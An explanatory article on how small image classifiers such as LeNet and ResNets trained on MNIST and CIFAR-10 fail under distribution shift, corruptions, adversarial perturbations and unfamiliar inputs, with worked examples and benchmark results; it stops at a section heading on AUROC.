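# Out-of-distribution and adversarial errors in small image classifiers, and what they show about larger AI systems

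## What is a small image classifier, and what counts as a failure?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs the name of a class, such as "7" or "ship". Nearly all current ones are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications, additions and simple cut-offs. The constants in these calculations, called parameters, are set by training on labelled pictures. A small image classifier has between tens of thousands and a few hundred million parameters and a narrow task, usually sorting pictures into ten classes. Such networks label more than 90% of ordinary test images correctly. They do worse on pictures from a different source than their training data, and they often label pictures of things outside their ten classes with high confidence. An attacker who alters the pixels slightly can make most of these networks fail on almost every image.

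### From pixels to confidences

A computer stores a grey image as one number per pixel, from 0 to 255, and a colour image as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A 32×32 colour image is therefore 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. In a convolutional network, the usual design for images, the early layers slide small filters across the picture and mark where simple patterns such as edges and corners appear. Later layers combine those marks into larger shapes. The last layer outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

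A formula called softmax turns the scores into confidences. If z₁, z₂ and so on are the scores, the confidence in class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … )

Suppose a picture gets a score of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for each of eight other classes. The exponentials of these scores are 148.4, 20.1 and eight 1s, which add up to 176.5. Dividing each by the total gives confidences of 84% for cat, 11% for dog and about 0.6% for each of the rest. The confidences always add up to 100% over the listed classes, so the network cannot answer "none of these". They also depend on the size of the scores, not just their order. Doubling every score keeps cat on top but raises its confidence from 84% to 98%. A confidence of 84% therefore does not necessarily mean an 84% chance of being right. Researchers call a network well calibrated when its confidence matches its chance of being right.

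During training, the loss measures how wrong an answer is. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct class. For the picture above, the loss is 0.17 if the correct class is cat and 2.17 if it is dog. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step computes the gradient on a batch of labelled images and moves every parameter slightly in the opposite direction. The CIFAR-10 networks in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) went through 64,000 such steps with 128 images in each. Standard training leaves the images unaltered, apart from harmless random crops and mirroring, and includes no defence against attack.

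The same calculation works with the parameters held fixed and the pixels as the variables. For a 32×32 colour image, the gradient then has 3,072 entries, one per colour value, and points in the direction where a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. Most attacks on classifiers start from this gradient.

### The datasets and the networks

Two collections of tiny images recur throughout this field. One is MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database*. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and each digit fits in a 20×20-pixel box in the middle of a 28×28 grey image. The digits came from the US standards agency NIST, which had collected a tidy batch from Census Bureau employees for training and a much messier batch from high-school students for testing. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two batches so that the training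 and test images would have the same character, and kept the writers in the two sets separate. Removing the mismatch is reasonable for comparing methods, but it means the scores don't show how well a model trained only on the tidy digits would read the messy ones. People can read essentially all of the digits, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), and the best models miss only a few odd ones.

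CIFAR-10 is harder. It contains 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with 1,000 test images per class (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

The networks that researchers train on these sets differ in size by a factor of several thousand. LeNet-5, a convolutional network from the 1990s built for reading characters, has about 60,000 parameters. Residual networks, or ResNets, add the input of each block of layers to its output, which makes very deep networks trainable. ResNet-18, a common choice for CIFAR-10, has more than 11 million parameters (Thakur, Chauhan and Gupta, 2023, *Efficient ResNets*). WideResNets, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis introduced in *Wide Residual Networks* (2016), have fewer but broader layers. In their naming scheme, WRN-28-10 has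 28 layers, each ten times as wide as in the original design. Most work on attacks against CIFAR-10 networks uses WRN-28-10 or WRN-34-10, according to *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). WRN-70-16, near the upper end, has 267 million parameters (*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, 2022).

A classifier's basic score is its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects these scores for networks without any defence, and the best on CIFAR-10 is 99.5%. The table lists typical networks and their scores.

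| Network | Parameters | Test set | Clean accuracy, standard training | Source of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 60,000 | MNIST | 99.05% | LeCun and colleagues |
| ResNet-20 | 270,000 | CIFAR-10 | 91.25% | *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* |
| ResNet-110 | 1.7 million | CIFAR-10 | 93.39% (mean of five runs) | *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* |
| ResNet-18 | over 11 million | CIFAR-10 | 93.02% | Bunzel |
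| WRN-28-10 | 36.5 million | CIFAR-10 | 95.83% | Zagoruyko and Komodakis |

More parameters help only up to a point. A ResNet with 1,202 layers and 19.4 million parameters scored 92.07%, lower than the 110-layer version, which has 1.7 million parameters. Training methods matter at least as much. Thakur and colleagues reached 96.04% with fewer than 5 million parameters.

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, are far larger than small image classifiers, but an exact ratio is not available because developers routinely keep the parameter counts of proprietary models secret (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026, *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*). The same paper mentions a language model with 67 billion parameters, which is about 250 times as many as WRN-70-16, 6,000 times as many as ResNet-18 and more than a million times as many as LeNet-5. The leading models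 of 2026 are probably larger still. Frontier models also produce text, code and actions of almost any kind, whereas a CIFAR-10 network picks one of ten words.

### Three ways to fail

Clean accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on images from the same source as its training data. An image from a different source is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which can cause two kinds of failure.

A shifted image still belongs to one of the network's classes but is newly collected, blurred, rotated or otherwise changed. The failure is an ordinary wrong answer, and researchers measure it as a loss of accuracy. Even a tiny change can lower accuracy. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the lost procedure for making MNIST and found a rounding error that left the average digit half a pixel off centre. Networks trained on correctly centred digits do substantially worse on the official test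 set.

An unknown-class image belongs to none of the classifier's classes. In Krizhevsky's definitions of the CIFAR-10 classes, for example, "automobile" includes saloon cars and SUVs, "truck" includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks. A CIFAR-10 network must still give a pickup one of its ten labels. No label would be correct, so accuracy is the wrong measure. The failure is high confidence, because low confidence would at least let the user set the image aside. Researchers therefore measure how well confidence, or some other score, separates unknown-class images from familiar ones.

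An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within a stated limit, so that the network misclassifies it. Without a limit, someone could paint a dog over a picture of a cat, and the network would not be wrong to label it a dog. The threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the network. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended networks, assumes an attacker who knows the network completely.

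Accuracy measures different things for shifted images and for attacked images. For blur, noise and similar corruptions, Croce and colleagues average accuracy over types and degrees of corruption, none of them chosen to defeat a particular network. An attack searches for the worst change to an image within the limit. A network can score well on the average even if nearly every image has some change within the limit that would make the network misclassify it.

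### Norms, budgets and robust accuracy

To state a limit exactly, researchers treat the alteration as a list of numbers, δ, with one entry for each colour value, and measure its size with a norm. Two norms dominate:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry, ignoring signs: max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance: the square root of δ₁² + δ₂² + … .

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm a perturbation is allowed to have. For CIFAR-10, the usual budgets are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

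In a 32×32 colour image, the ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker change all 3,072 values, but none by more than 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. If every value moves by the full 8 steps, the ℓ2 norm of the change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. An attacker with the ℓ2 budget can move every value by only 2.3 steps if the change is spread evenly, but can move a single value by 127 steps if the rest stay fixed. Each budget therefore allows changes that the other forbids, though Bunzel treats the ℓ2 budget as the weaker threat, and defended networks do score higher under it.

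The budgets are small so that the correct label stays the same, but they are a poor guide to what people see as similar. Sliding a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, yet usually exceeds both budgets by a wide margin. Croce and colleagues therefore call resistance to changes within these budgets necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

An attack adds a change δ to an image x with correct class y. It succeeds if δ is within the budget and the classifier gives x + δ its highest score for a class other than y. The exact robust accuracy is the share of test images for which no such δ exists. It can never exceed clean accuracy, because the budget includes δ = 0.

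Nobody can compute robust accuracy by checking every allowed version of every picture. With whole steps from −8 to +8 there are 17 options per colour value, so about 10³⁷⁸⁰ versions of a single picture lie within the ℓ∞ budget (somewhat fewer where values are already close to 0 or 255). Other exact methods do not scale to large networks either, since the problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. In practice, robust accuracy means the share of images still classified correctly after the strongest attack that anyone has tried. This is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack can only lower it. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* reports results for a WRN-28-10 trained against attacks, with a clean accuracy of 84.62%. The same network scored 55.90% under one common attack, 53.15% under a second, and 51.66% under AutoAttack, a fixed set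 of four attacks that serves as the standard test. Mathematical certificates give a lower bound, often a very pessimistic one.

### What a test set can measure

An accuracy measured on 10,000 images is an estimate. Yadav and Bottou calculate its margin of error with the textbook formula, which gives a 95% margin of about ±2 × √(ν(1 − ν)/n) for an error rate ν on n independent images. For a network with 93% accuracy, ν is 0.07 and the margin is about half a percentage point. ResNet-18 and ResNet-110 are only 0.37 points apart in the table, so we can't tell from those two scores alone which network is better.

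Ranking two networks by accuracy takes fewer images than measuring either one's error rate, if both are tested on the same images. In an example from Yadav and Bottou, one network makes 200 errors and another makes 170, and their separate margins of error overlap. But the first network alone misclassifies 40 of the images, the second alone misclassifies 10, and a split that uneven is very unlikely to be due to chance.

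Reusing a test set can also make classifiers look more accurate than they are, because researchers keep the designs that happen to do well on it. MNIST allowed an unusually clean check of this. Its makers had prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, and Yadav and Bottou reconstructed the other 50,000. A variant of LeNet-5 had an error rate of 0.82% (± 0.2) on the official digits and 1.08% (± 0.1) on the reconstructed ones, which is about a third higher, although the margins just overlap. The ranking of methods stayed broadly the same. Old benchmark scores therefore somewhat overstate accuracy, but they are more reliable for comparing methods.

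Rare failures are harder to measure. If a network makes no errors on 10,000 images, the formula gives a margin of zero, which is wrong. A better bound is the highest true error rate, p, that would still leave a 5% chance of a perfect score. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/10,000, or 0.03%. Statisticians call this shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of images, the rule of three. A network with a perfect score could therefore still get about one image in 3,300 wrong. A fault that affects one image in 100,000 would cause no errors in about nine out of ten such tests.

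Some of the test labels are also wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels and showed each flagged image to five people. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. They found 15 errors in MNIST (0.15%) and 54 in CIFAR-10 (0.54%). For 18 of the 54, a majority preferred the algorithm's suggestion; for most of the others, people could not agree on any label. These are minimum figures, since nobody checked the images that the algorithm didn't flag. The effect is minor for a network with 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which makes 700 errors, because at most 54 of them could come from these labels. A network with 99.5% accuracy makes only 50 errors, fewer than the number of doubtful labels, so the last few tenths of a point are no longer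 a good measure of its ability to recognise objects.

All these margins assume that the test images are drawn at random from the source that matters. A larger MNIST test set would give a more precise estimate of the error rate on MNIST digits, but it would not measure the error rate on rotated digits, digits altered by an attacker, or letters, each of which needs a separate test.

Researchers disagree about whether the failures of such networks are any guide to systems many thousands of times larger. König and colleagues argue that experiments on small models cannot settle whether a result carries over, and that someone has to check at the larger scale. For image classifiers, the dispute is about which of the three failures persist at that scale, and whether mislabelling a thumbnail has much in common with an error by a system that writes software.

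## How much accuracy is lost when the images change?

Standard networks that misclassify 5 to 7% of the CIFAR-10 test images misclassify roughly 11 to 15% of new photographs gathered in the same way, and about 30% of images with added noise, blur or fog. They misclassify almost every image if someone picks the worst small rotation and shift for each one. Training on more varied images reduces these losses in accuracy, in some cases by more than half. For many kinds of change, a network's accuracy on the original images predicts its accuracy on the changed images well.

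### New photographs of the same ten classes

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to build a second CIFAR-10 test set as similar to the first as possible. The original images came from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million thumbnails gathered by entering about 75,000 nouns into search engines. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its noun and kept the 25 most common nouns for each class. They then picked unused thumbnails for the same nouns in the same proportions. The proportions matter because a class's name doesn't show which nouns are most common in it. For example, the most common noun under "airplane" is "stealth bomber".

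One author chose candidates according to the original labelling instructions, and a second threw out unclear ones. They removed near-duplicates and ran no classifier on the images while collecting them. Researchers now call the resulting set of about 2,000 images CIFAR-10.1.

All 30 classifiers were less accurate on the new images, by 4 to 15 percentage points. The table shows five of them. AlexNet is an early deep network from 2012, and DARC and Shake-Shake are later relatives of ResNet. Cutout is a training method that blanks out a random square of each image.

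| Network | Accuracy, old test set | Accuracy, new test set | Error rate multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 82.0% | 68.9% | 1.7 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 2.3 |
| WRN-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 2.5 |
| DARC | 96.6% | 89.5% | 3.1 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1% | 93.0% | 2.4 |

The newest designs' lead over older ones grew on the new images. It should have shrunk if years of competition had fitted the networks to the old test images. Across the 30 classifiers, each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.6 extra points on the new one, and the ranking hardly changed. Shake-Shake with Cutout, for example, led a standard ResNet by 4 points on the old set and by 8 on the new one. These results alone can't rule out overfitting that inflated every score equally. But Recht and colleagues also reshuffled the old training and test images and retrained three networks,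 which scored about as well on the newly held-out images as on the official test set.

None of the other explanations tested accounts for much of the gap. The margin of error from chance is only about 1.2 points. About 800 of the old test images have near-duplicates in the training set, which could explain at most 1 point. Retuning a network's training settings recovered 0.6 points. The images that every network got wrong were still recognisable to people.

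The remaining explanation is a slight difference between the two sets of images. Adding half of the new images (1,010) to the 50,000 training images barely improved accuracy. Recht and colleagues take this as evidence against a large difference, though the addition was small. *AutoSciDACT* (2025) later confirmed with a statistical test that the two sets differ.

A slight difference between the old and new test sets can be enough to raise error rates. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture of easy and hard images. Suppose that hard images are ten times as error-prone as easy ones and make up 5% of the old set and 15% of the new one. A network that gets 4% of easy images wrong then gets 5.8% of the old set wrong (0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 40) and 9.4% of the new one. The error rate would rise by a factor of 1.62 for every network, so the ranking would stay the same. The actual factors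 vary from 1.7 to 3.1, so the mixture is at best part of the explanation.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10, with 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they reported that accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) found that the new set was biased by the way its makers matched its images to the originals, which relied on how often annotators had accepted each image's label. Accuracy also falls by about 10 points on CIFAR-10.2, a second replica of CIFAR-10, but *Deephys* (2023) found many mislabelled and difficult images in it. Some of the measured loss on such sets may therefore come from the new labels and the choice of images.

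### Noise, blur and fog

Corruptions move the images further, and in a way that researchers can control. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, defined 15 types in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

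Each of the 15 types of corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 corrupted versions of every test image. The CIFAR-10 edition of the benchmark is called CIFAR-10-C. The rules discourage training on these corruptions because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a network classifies images with changes that were absent from its training data.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet. For each corruption, they add up the network's error rates at the five severities and divide by AlexNet's total. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these ratios over the 15 corruptions.

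Suppose a network's error rates under Gaussian noise are 10, 15, 20, 30 and 45%, which add up to 120, while AlexNet's add up to 300. The ratio is 40%. If the network's error rates under brightness changes add up to 45 and AlexNet's to 60, that ratio is 75%. With only these two corruptions, the mCE would be the average of the two ratios, 57.5%. The network makes far fewer errors under brightness changes (9% on average, against 24% under noise), but its advantage over AlexNet is smaller there. On CIFAR-10-C, researchers usually skip the division by AlexNet's errors and report the average error rate, which would be 16.5% in this example.

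A network may have a low mCE only because it is more accurate on all images, including clean ones. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 has a clean error rate of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7%, compared with 43.5% and 100% for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error rate from its error rates on corrupted images before dividing. ResNet-50 did slightly worse than AlexNet on this measure, so its lead on corrupted images came from its higher accuracy on clean ones.

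*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) used CIFAR-10-C to compare standard training with a form of data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of the images. Its method puts each image through three chains of random operations, such as small rotations, and blends the results with the original. An extra term in the loss penalises the network if its confidences differ between the original and the altered copies. The method excludes every operation that resembles one of the test corruptions.

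With standard training, a 100-layer DenseNet had an error rate of 30.7% on CIFAR-10-C. A network of the same design in the replication study had error rates of 4.5% on the old test set and 12.4% on the new one. Training with AugMix cut the error rate on CIFAR-10-C from 30.7% to 12.7% for the DenseNet and from 26.9% to 11.2% for a 40-layer WideResNet.

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) applies 15 corruptions, chosen from a list of 31, to images of handwritten digits. Each corruption has one fixed severity, strong enough to cause errors but weak enough for people to read the digit. A simple convolutional network with 99.22% accuracy on clean digits averages 90.7% on the corrupted ones, so its error rate is about twelve times as high. Accuracy stays above 98% under shot noise but falls to 67% when only the outlines of the digits remain and to 56% when the digits are shifted sideways or vertically.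 Those two corruptions cause more than half of all the errors on the corrupted digits.

Mu and Gilmer also tested whether training on some corruptions helps with others. When they trained the network on the same corruption as in the test, accuracy returned to about 99%. When they trained it on every corruption in their list except the one in the test, average accuracy across the full list rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Accuracy on some corruptions fell, including a drop from 91% to 75% on digits with an inverted stripe. Varied training can improve accuracy on unfamiliar corruptions, as AugMix did on CIFAR-10-C, but Mu and Gilmer's results show that it doesn't always help much.

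Training a network to resist adversarial attacks doesn't reliably protect it against other image changes. Three adversarially trained networks averaged 79 to 81% accuracy on MNIST-C, and one scored 10% on brightened digits, which is no better than guessing. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) also found no significant benefit from adversarial training on MNIST-C, but training with random noise did help.

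### Random and worst-case rotations

All the error rates so far are averages over changes that nobody tailored to a particular network. Rotations and shifts show how much this matters, because researchers can test a network on both random changes and the worst change for each image, drawn from the same range. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction. For the worst case, they tried 775 combinations on every image (31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts) and counted the image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all of them.

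| Test set and training | Clean accuracy | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, random rotations and shifts | 99.5% | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten at each step | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |

A random change lowers the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 32 percentage points, and the worst change lowers it by 90. Cutting off the image's corners is not the main cause, since worst-case accuracy was still only 6.6% when Engstrom and colleagues added a black border to keep the whole image in the frame and trained on such images.

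Testing ten random changes per image and counting the worst result lowers accuracy to 20.1%, so an attacker does not need 775 attempts. If every image had the same 39% chance of being misclassified after each change, fewer than 1% would be classified correctly all ten times. The actual share is far higher, so some images are clearly much more robust than others, but hardly any are classified correctly across the whole range of changes.

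Training on randomly rotated and shifted images removes almost all of the accuracy loss when test images are rotated and shifted at random. It also helps when the worst rotation and shift are chosen for each image, but the classifier still misclassifies about 41% of CIFAR-10 images. Training on the worst of ten random changes at each step helps more. Combining this training with a majority vote over several randomly moved copies of each test image raised worst-case accuracy to 82%.

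### Accuracy on the line

The regularity in the replication study is common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained about 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern convolutional networks, and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on clean images. They rescaled both axes with the probit function, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On these axes the models fall close to a straight line.

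R², the usual measure of fit, is 1 for a perfect line and 0 for no linear relation. It was 0.995 for CIFAR-10.1, 0.997 for CIFAR-10.2, 0.990 for fog and 0.991 for CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but images from ImageNet. Bigger networks, longer training and more training images from the same source move a model along the line but not off it.

Miller and colleagues also describe a simplified case in which the line follows from the mathematics. Two classes form round clouds of points centred on μ and −μ, with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ has accuracy

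Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse of the probit. Now multiply μ by α and the spread by γ, and push the centres some distance in a random direction. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to θ, so the push has little effect. The probit of the accuracy is simply multiplied by α/γ, whatever the classifier. If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy gets 87.5% on the shifted data, and one with 99% gets 94.8%.

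The line gives a way to separate robustness from general skill. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define effective robustness as

accuracy on shifted images − the accuracy that the line predicts from clean accuracy.

The line is fitted to models with no special protection, so an ordinary model has an effective robustness of about zero. In the replication study, the line predicts an accuracy of about 92% on the new images for Shake-Shake with Cutout. The model scored 93.0%, so its effective robustness is about +1 point. DARC scored 89.5% against a prediction of about 91%, which gives it an effective robustness of about −1.5 points. With 2,000 test images, differences of this size are barely distinguishable from chance.

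A method could score high by lowering clean accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy only a little, so Taori and colleagues also check whether accuracy on the shifted images rises. Few of the 204 ImageNet models they tested passed both tests, and robustness to artificial corruptions was at best a weak predictor of robustness on newly collected photographs. A good score on CIFAR-10-C is therefore poor evidence that a network will stay accurate on pictures from a new camera or a new source.

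The line fails in several known cases:

- **Gaussian noise.** On CIFAR-10 images with ordinary Gaussian noise, R² is only 0.44, so networks with equal clean accuracy can differ widely. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images themselves, R² rose to 0.93, as their theory suggests it should.
- **Tissue slides from a new hospital.** In Camelyon17, a tumour-detection task with two classes, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is pure guessing, to 95% on an unfamiliar one.
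- **Bad training labels.** *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found that when models memorise wrong labels and the data contain irrelevant features, higher clean accuracy can go with lower accuracy on shifted data.
- **Different training data.** Models that Miller and colleagues trained on ImageNet alone, and then tested on the CIFAR-10 classes, lost less on CIFAR-10.2 than the line predicts. Pretrained models that they trained further on CIFAR-10 returned to the line.
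- **Attacks.** The simplified theory needs a direction of change that is independent of the classifier. An attacker who knows θ can push straight along it, and clean accuracy then says little about the result.

### Error rates now, and predicting them without labels

Corruptions have become much less damaging since 2019. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, reached 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. They added a million computer-generated images to the training data and repainted some of the images in the styles of paintings, so that texture became a less reliable clue than shape. They also used TrivialAugment, which makes random alterations to images, normally including brightness and contrast changes. AugMix had excluded those changes because they overlap with the test, so part of the improvement may come from training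 on alterations similar to the test corruptions. The same approach reached only 74.9% on the 100-class version and 50.86% on a 200-class set of small ImageNet pictures.

Another approach adapts the network to the corrupted images. *Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement* (2025) lists 10.83 for an adapted ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10-C, apparently its error rate in percent. The method needs images from the new source, which makes the task easier in one respect.

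Progress on newly collected photographs is harder to estimate. If the linear fit from the 2018 replication still holds, the best clean accuracy in Bunzel's collection, 99.5%, would correspond to about 96% on CIFAR-10.1, or roughly eight times the error rate on the old test set. This estimate extrapolates beyond the networks Recht and colleagues tested.

Users who move a classifier to a new setting usually have images but no labels, so they can't measure its accuracy. They also can't predict it from the line relating accuracy on familiar images to accuracy on new ones until someone has labelled enough new images to locate that line. Several methods are designed to estimate accuracy from network outputs, without labels for the new images. One sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled familiar images above it matches the accuracy on those images, then uses the share of new images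 above the same threshold as the estimate. Another uses the rate at which pairs of networks agree, which can be measured without labels and also tends to follow a line between familiar and new images.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. It counted a method as effective if its ranking of the models correlated above 0.7 with the true ranking. On CIFAR-10-C, nine of the ten passed, and the tenth ranked the models almost backwards. On CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and STL-10, which contain separately collected photographs, only four passed. Small test sets explain some of this, because accuracy measured on 2,000 images has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, which blurs the true ranking. But CINIC-10 has 70,000 images, and only the same four methods passed there. Most of these methods therefore work best on the artificial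 changes that researchers commonly use to develop them.

Even when the ranking is correct, the estimated accuracy can be wrong. In *ALSA* (2025), the average error of the estimates ranged from 1.2 to 5.7 points on CIFAR-10.1 and from 0.6 to 8.7 on CIFAR-10.2, depending on the method. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), the simplest estimate, the network's average confidence, was off by about 33 points on artificially shifted CIFAR-10 images, while the best combination of methods was off by less than 3.

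Even the mild shift to new photographs can invalidate guarantees based on old images. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested classifiers that output a set of possible labels, with the size of the set tuned on familiar images so that it would contain the correct label 80% of the time. The sets contained the correct label for only 66% of the images in CIFAR-10.1 and 64% in CIFAR-10.2.

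## Do small classifiers know when an image is unfamiliar?

Small classifiers can detect unfamiliar images only to a limited extent. Networks usually give lower confidence to images of unknown classes than to familiar images, but the two ranges overlap widely. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 58% of unknown-class images at a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. More effective scores computed from the same network have cut that share to about 13%, on test images that were mostly scenes, textures and house numbers. Images of classes that resemble the known ones are still much harder to detect.

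### Near-certain answers to meaningless images

Because softmax confidences add up to 100%, a ten-class network's top confidence can't fall below 10%. An output of 10% for every class would still mark an image as unfamiliar, but standard training doesn't encourage that output, because every training image belongs to one of the classes.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for images that a network labels with high confidence, whatever they look like. Their evolutionary search started from random pixels, changed some of them at random, and kept a new image whenever it raised the network's confidence in some class above the previous best. Within 50 rounds, the search found images for each of the ten digits that look like television static but that a version of LeNet labelled as that digit with 99.99% confidence. The same network misclassified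 only 0.94% of ordinary test digits.

A variant of the search built images from regular patterns instead of separate pixels. These images also reached 99.99% confidence, and they give some idea of what the network responds to. Images labelled "1" tended to contain vertical bars, and images labelled "2" tended to contain a horizontal bar in the lower half.

Adding an eleventh class for such images did not protect the digit classifier. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 of the patterned images to the training set under a new label, retrained the network and ran the search again. The search found new images that the retrained network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. They repeated the process 15 times, until the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, and the search still succeeded. On ImageNet, a single round of retraining worked much better, cutting the network's median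 confidence on the patterned images from 88% to 12%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that such patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

Their main explanation is that a classifier learns the boundaries between classes, not which images are common. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the region on the "7" side of every boundary can be far larger than the region that real sevens occupy. The classifier will label an image deep inside that larger region a "7" with high confidence, even if the image looks nothing like a seven.

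These images were found by deliberate search, so they don't show how often a network would be this confident about an image it was given by chance. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) measured average confidence on several kinds of input that weren't selected this way. A CIFAR-10 WideResNet's confidence in its top class averaged 72% on photographs of scenes and 77% on random noise. A small MNIST network averaged 91% on random noise and 92% on typeface characters, more than the 86% it averaged on digits it misclassified.

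### Why confidence can grow with distance

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that some of this overconfidence results from the usual network design. Most image networks use the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The proof covers ReLU networks with ordinary, convolutional and residual layers.

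1. For a given input, each ReLU either passes its number on or outputs zero. While this on-off pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so the score of class k is a linear function of the input: fₖ(x) = vₖ·x + aₖ.
2. There are finitely many on-off patterns. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex region, which means that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.
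3. Multiply every value of an input x by a factor α. As α grows, the input αx moves outwards along a straight line. The line cannot leave a convex region and come back, and there are finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
4. In this last region, the gap between the scores of classes k and j is α(vₖ − vⱼ)·x + (aₖ − aⱼ). The class with the largest vₖ·x therefore pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
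5. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores, so the confidence in that class approaches 100%.

Suppose there are only two classes, and along some line the score for cat is 0.2α + 1 and the score for dog is 0.1α + 3. At α = 1 the answer is dog, with 87% confidence. The classes tie at α = 20. At α = 50 the answer is cat with 95% confidence, and at α = 100 the confidence is 99.97%.

The theorem requires a mild condition, that no two classes have identical v in the last region, and makes an exception for rare inputs where two classes tie. Dividing all scores by a constant before the softmax doesn't help, because a larger α cancels the division. Radial basis function networks don't have this flaw. Their scores depend on the distance to the training examples, and Hein and colleagues proved that their confidences become nearly equal far from all the training examples.

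The theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum, which limits α. It also doesn't cover a photograph of an unknown object, whose pixels are in the normal range, or specify how large α must be. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by increasing values of α until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median α needed was 1.5 for an MNIST network and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 network. When they then forced the pixels back into the permitted range, confidence still exceeded 95% for 98.7% of the images on MNIST and 99.9% on CIFAR-10, so the problem also occurs within the range of valid images, at least for noise.

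### AUROC and FPR95

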